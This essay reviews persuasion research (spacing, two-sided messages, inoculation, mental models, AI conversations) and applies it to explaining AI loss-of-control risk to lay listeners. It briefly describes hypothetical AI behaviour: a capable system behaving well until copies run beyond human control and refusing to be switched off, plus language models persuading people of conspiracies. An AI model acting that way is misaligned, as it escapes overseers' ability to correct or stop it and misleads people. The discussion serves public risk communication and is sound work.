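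The strongest evidence for explaining a mechanism comes from research on climate change. *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (Ranney and Clark, 2016) found that almost no Americans could explain how global warming works. The Earth gives off the sun's energy as infrared light, and greenhouse gases slow its escape. Between 2 and 45 minutes of instruction produced a lasting improvement in understanding and made conservatives as well as liberals more inclined to accept that warming is happening. Seven well-chosen statistics also increased acceptance, so explaining a mechanism isn't the only way to persuade people. Physicists also agree on the greenhouse effect, whereas AI researchers dispute every step of the argument about losing control of AI. A listener who understands that argument well may use the knowledge to find the step they doubt.

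### Coming back to it

In the Dutch elderly-care experiment, repetition made opinions stronger and longer-lasting. The effect of one article halved about every 8 days during the first two weeks, while the effect of four articles halved about every 23 days after the last one. These half-lives are rough because each comes from only two measurements, but the difference is large.

Research on memory suggests that spacing helps because the effort of retrieving something partly forgotten strengthens the memory. Cepeda and colleagues (2006) reviewed 317 experiments on spaced practice and found that people generally remember more when they spread their study out than when they do it all at once. Most of those experiments used word lists and similar material, so the Dutch result is closer to the problem a speaker faces.

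One weakness of the study is that its four articles made the same case with varying arguments, so their readers had heard more reasons as well as more repetition. Repetition strengthened the effect significantly only for the articles about disadvantages, which is mildly encouraging for people whose message is a warning. The figures hardly support the conclusion by Lecheler and colleagues that effects lasted longest among people with moderate political knowledge. Six weeks after the start, the estimated effect was 0.45 for people with little knowledge, 0.47 for those with a moderate amount and 0.48 for those with a lot. Only the middle figure was statistically significant, and it was also the most precise estimate.

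Repeating a message once may only maintain an opinion. In the experiment about Bulgaria and Romania, a second article with the same slant mostly kept opinions where they were, although the published version, *What a difference a day makes?*, reports that effects can grow when the second article soon follows the first. Too many repeats can annoy people. Lecheler and colleagues mention research on persuasion in which agreement started to fall after about three repetitions, though readers tolerated four news articles.

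The listener can also do the repeating. Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students read a short passage and then either reread it or try to write down what they remembered. A week later, those who had tried to recall it remembered 56% of the ideas, while those who had reread it remembered 42%. So asking listeners to put the worry in their own words helps them remember it, and is also a good way to check their understanding.

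### Answering the other side in advance

A two-sided message includes arguments against its own position. O'Keefe's 1999 review of experiments found that two-sided messages are slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages when they answer those arguments, and slightly less persuasive when they only mention them. This fits AI Impacts' first round, in which unanswered objections seemed to lower people's estimates.

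A two-sided message may seem no more effective than a one-sided one until someone argues against it. Lumsdaine and Janis showed this in a 1953 study. Students heard a radio program arguing that the Soviet Union could not produce large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. One version gave only supporting arguments, and the other also addressed opposing ones. A week later, half the students heard a program that argued the opposite.

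| | Net shift toward the program's view, no reply heard | Net shift after hearing the reply |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided program | 64% | 2% |
| Two-sided program | 69% | 61% |

If the study had stopped after the first program, the two versions would have seemed about equally good. Nearly all the experiments on AI messages stopped at that point.

Inoculation, which William McGuire developed in the early 1960s and compared to a vaccine, works on a similar principle. The speaker warns listeners that someone will attack their view, shows them a weakened form of the attack, and refutes it. The warning gives people a motive to defend their view, and the refutation gives them counterarguments and practice. Banas and Rains (2010) pooled 54 comparisons and found that inoculated people resisted later attacks better than people who had received no message (*d* = 0.43) and, by a smaller margin, better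 than people who had heard only supporting arguments (*d* = 0.22).

Inoculation wears off too. Maertens and colleagues (2021) studied a game that teaches people to recognize misleading news. Its effect faded within two months when players weren't tested regularly, but lasted at least three months when they were, apparently because the tests reinforced what they had learned.

Presenting a weakened objection should make an honest speaker uneasy. A speaker can easily refute "AI can't be dangerous because it has no body" and still leave the listener unprepared for a serious critic. A listener who later hears the full objection may feel that the speaker hid it. It's safer to give the objection as a good critic would put it and to concede whatever is true in it. Inoculation also works for any side. A critic might say, "The doomers will tell you it won't let itself be switched off, but that's from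 the movies." This states the argument and answers it in one sentence, and a listener who hears it first will be harder to convince of the risk.

### Finding the wrong belief that matters

All of this assumes that the speaker knows what the listener thinks already. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends finding out before writing anything, and gives "inform people about AI risk" as an example of a goal too vague to work with. The mental-models method, which Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and two colleagues set out in *Risk Communication* (2002), is a way of finding out. It has five steps:

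1. Experts draw a diagram of what causes the risk and what could reduce it.
2. Interviewers ask a few dozen lay people open questions, starting with something like "Tell me about radon," and let them talk. A questionnaire at this stage would reveal only the misunderstandings its writers had already thought of.
3. A survey of a larger group measures how common each belief from the interviews is.
4. The writers compare those beliefs with the experts' diagram and draft a message about the errors that affect people's decisions.
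5. They test the draft on new people and revise it.

Radon shows why the interviews are useful. Some people believed that the gas contaminates a house permanently, as long-lived nuclear waste would. If that were true, testing would have little point, since a bad result would only reveal that the house was ruined. In fact radon decays within days, so the problem goes away once the owner stops more from coming in. One sentence about decay corrects the belief, which a leaflet with better statistics on lung cancer would have left unchanged.

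Lay people hold many wrong beliefs about AI, but most don't matter here. Someone may think that a chatbot looks up its answers in a giant database, but correcting that wouldn't by itself tell them whether people could lose control of a more capable system. The belief that AI does only what a programmer typed in matters much more. Nobody seems to have published a full mental-models study of how the public thinks AI could escape control. Rethink Priorities' survey of people who disagreed with the 2023 extinction statement is a partial substitute for the interviews such a study would include.

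Contradicting a wrong belief isn't enough to remove it. In experiments by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read that a warehouse fire had started near a closet containing paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many went on blaming the paint, but they blamed it less when the correction supplied another cause, such as evidence of arson. Similarly, "It isn't programmed" leaves listeners without an explanation of how AI is made, and adding "They train it" gives them one.

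### What a short conversation can do

The most striking recent evidence of durable change comes from conversations with an AI system. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes, according to Neuroscience News. Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. That figure is relative, so someone who rated their belief at 80 out of 100 would typically have dropped to about 64, still believing the theory but with more doubt.

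The study's exact numbers may change. A version of its data archive posted on September 29, 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), includes a file labeled as a correction and gives 2,044 people in the main analyses. But Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, an overlapping team, found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the general approach also works on a much older set of beliefs.

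Costello and colleagues later varied parts of the conversation to see which one mattered. According to *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025), the effect disappeared when the AI tried to persuade people without giving evidence, but remained when it gave the facts without trying to persuade anyone.

Corbett and Tangen's experiment suggests that the effect of reading the facts may also outlast the added benefit of conversation. They recruited 375 people who believed a myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. Some discussed the myth they believed most strongly with an AI system for three rounds, some read a textbook-style passage about it, and some chatted with the AI about an unrelated subject. Right afterwards and ten days later, those who had discussed the myth believed it less than those who had read the passage. After two months the two groups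 believed it about equally, and both still believed it less than people who had chatted about something else. This is a preprint that other researchers had not yet reviewed, but it is encouraging for anyone who can't talk to every listener but can give them a page that addresses the right mistake.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the same kind of dialogue can also persuade people of conspiracy theories, so the findings above don't show that conversation favors the truth. The researchers measured belief before the conversation, right after it and again after telling participants what the study was about, so the study doesn't show how long the new beliefs would have lasted.

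The comparison with AI risk is also loose. The people in these experiments held beliefs that well-established facts contradict. A stranger with no settled view of superintelligence has no such belief to give up, and experts disagree about it. Nor can a human speaker produce relevant evidence on any subject within seconds. But a speaker can follow the same order, first asking what the listener thinks and why, then answering that reason with a fact.

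### Studies of AI messages with a later measurement

At the Harvard event in March 2026, the audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept theirs the same. The share who felt very or completely confident in their answer grew from 17% to 28%.

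This audience was self-selected and already unusual before anyone spoke. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers nearly the same question, and their median answer was 5%. Another forty people filled in the audience's first survey but not its second. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the rise among those who stayed overstates the effect.

Kestin and Soares report no later survey, and the anonymous polling would have made it difficult to follow up with the same people. A later survey would have been useful because theories of persuasion disagree about whether the change would last. The audience heard Soares answer objections, which should make a change last. But the newcomers, who moved most, had little knowledge to connect their new views with, so theirs may be less likely to last. If their 12-point shift halved every week, less than one point would be left after four weeks.

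Other studies of AI messages provide little evidence about lasting effects. The Existential Risk Observatory put the share of people who changed their minds and stayed that way at 22%. Battiston and colleagues found no lasting effect after two months, but their study concerned statements about jobs and the economy. Apart from the Observatory's work, no study seems to have measured the effect of a message about extinction or loss of control after the day people saw it. No study seems to have checked whether people could still explain the reason for the worry a week later.

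A follow-up would take little work. Researchers who recruit people online can usually contact them again, and two questions a month later would be enough: "How likely do you think this is?" and "Why do some people worry about it?"

### Three contacts with one listener

Until someone runs that study, a speaker has to rely on research on other topics. Suppose the listener is Rosa, a nurse who has lunch with the speaker most weeks and assumes that AI does what programmers tell it to. Nobody has tested the following sequence as a whole.

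In the first conversation, which takes about a minute, the speaker tries to leave the listener with one causal idea: "AI companies train these systems rather than writing them by hand, so they can't fully check what one is aiming at. They could end up with a very capable system aiming at the wrong thing." This replaces the belief most likely to mislead her. The speaker leaves out dates, percentages and famous signatories, because she would soon forget most of them and might forget the idea as well. Then the speaker asks how she would explain the idea to someone at work.

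About a week later they talk for ten minutes. The speaker starts by asking "What do you remember about that AI thing?" instead of summarizing, so that Rosa has to recall the idea herself. If she says "Something about robots," the speaker goes back to the one idea and doesn't add to it. If she says "They don't really know what it's after," she has remembered the gist, and the speaker asks what she finds hardest to believe and responds to that. If she doubts that AI would ever do something its makers didn't want, for example, the speaker can describe the Hugging Face break-in and admit that poor security helped make it possible.

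The likeliest objection is probably "Why not just switch it off?", and Rosa should hear it from the speaker before she hears it from someone who thinks it settles the matter. If there may be no third conversation, it belongs at the end of the second. The speaker could say:

> We can generally switch off today's AI systems, and that's a real protection. People will tell you we can always do this. The worry is that a more capable system could behave well until copies of it are running somewhere we don't control. Nobody knows whether that could happen, but you can't rule it out if you can't check what the system is aiming at.

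The last sentence leads back to the idea from the first conversation, so she comes across it a third time in a new setting. The speaker can then play the sceptic and let her answer. If she still thinks that people would notice in time, more repetition will probably only annoy her.

A speaker won't get a second conversation with a stranger on a train, but can still explain the one causal idea and answer the question about the off switch if it comes up. The speaker can also name a longer article or video, though most strangers won't look for it. The full sequence suits people who see the same listeners again, such as teachers, coworkers, members of a congregation and creators whose subscribers come back each week.
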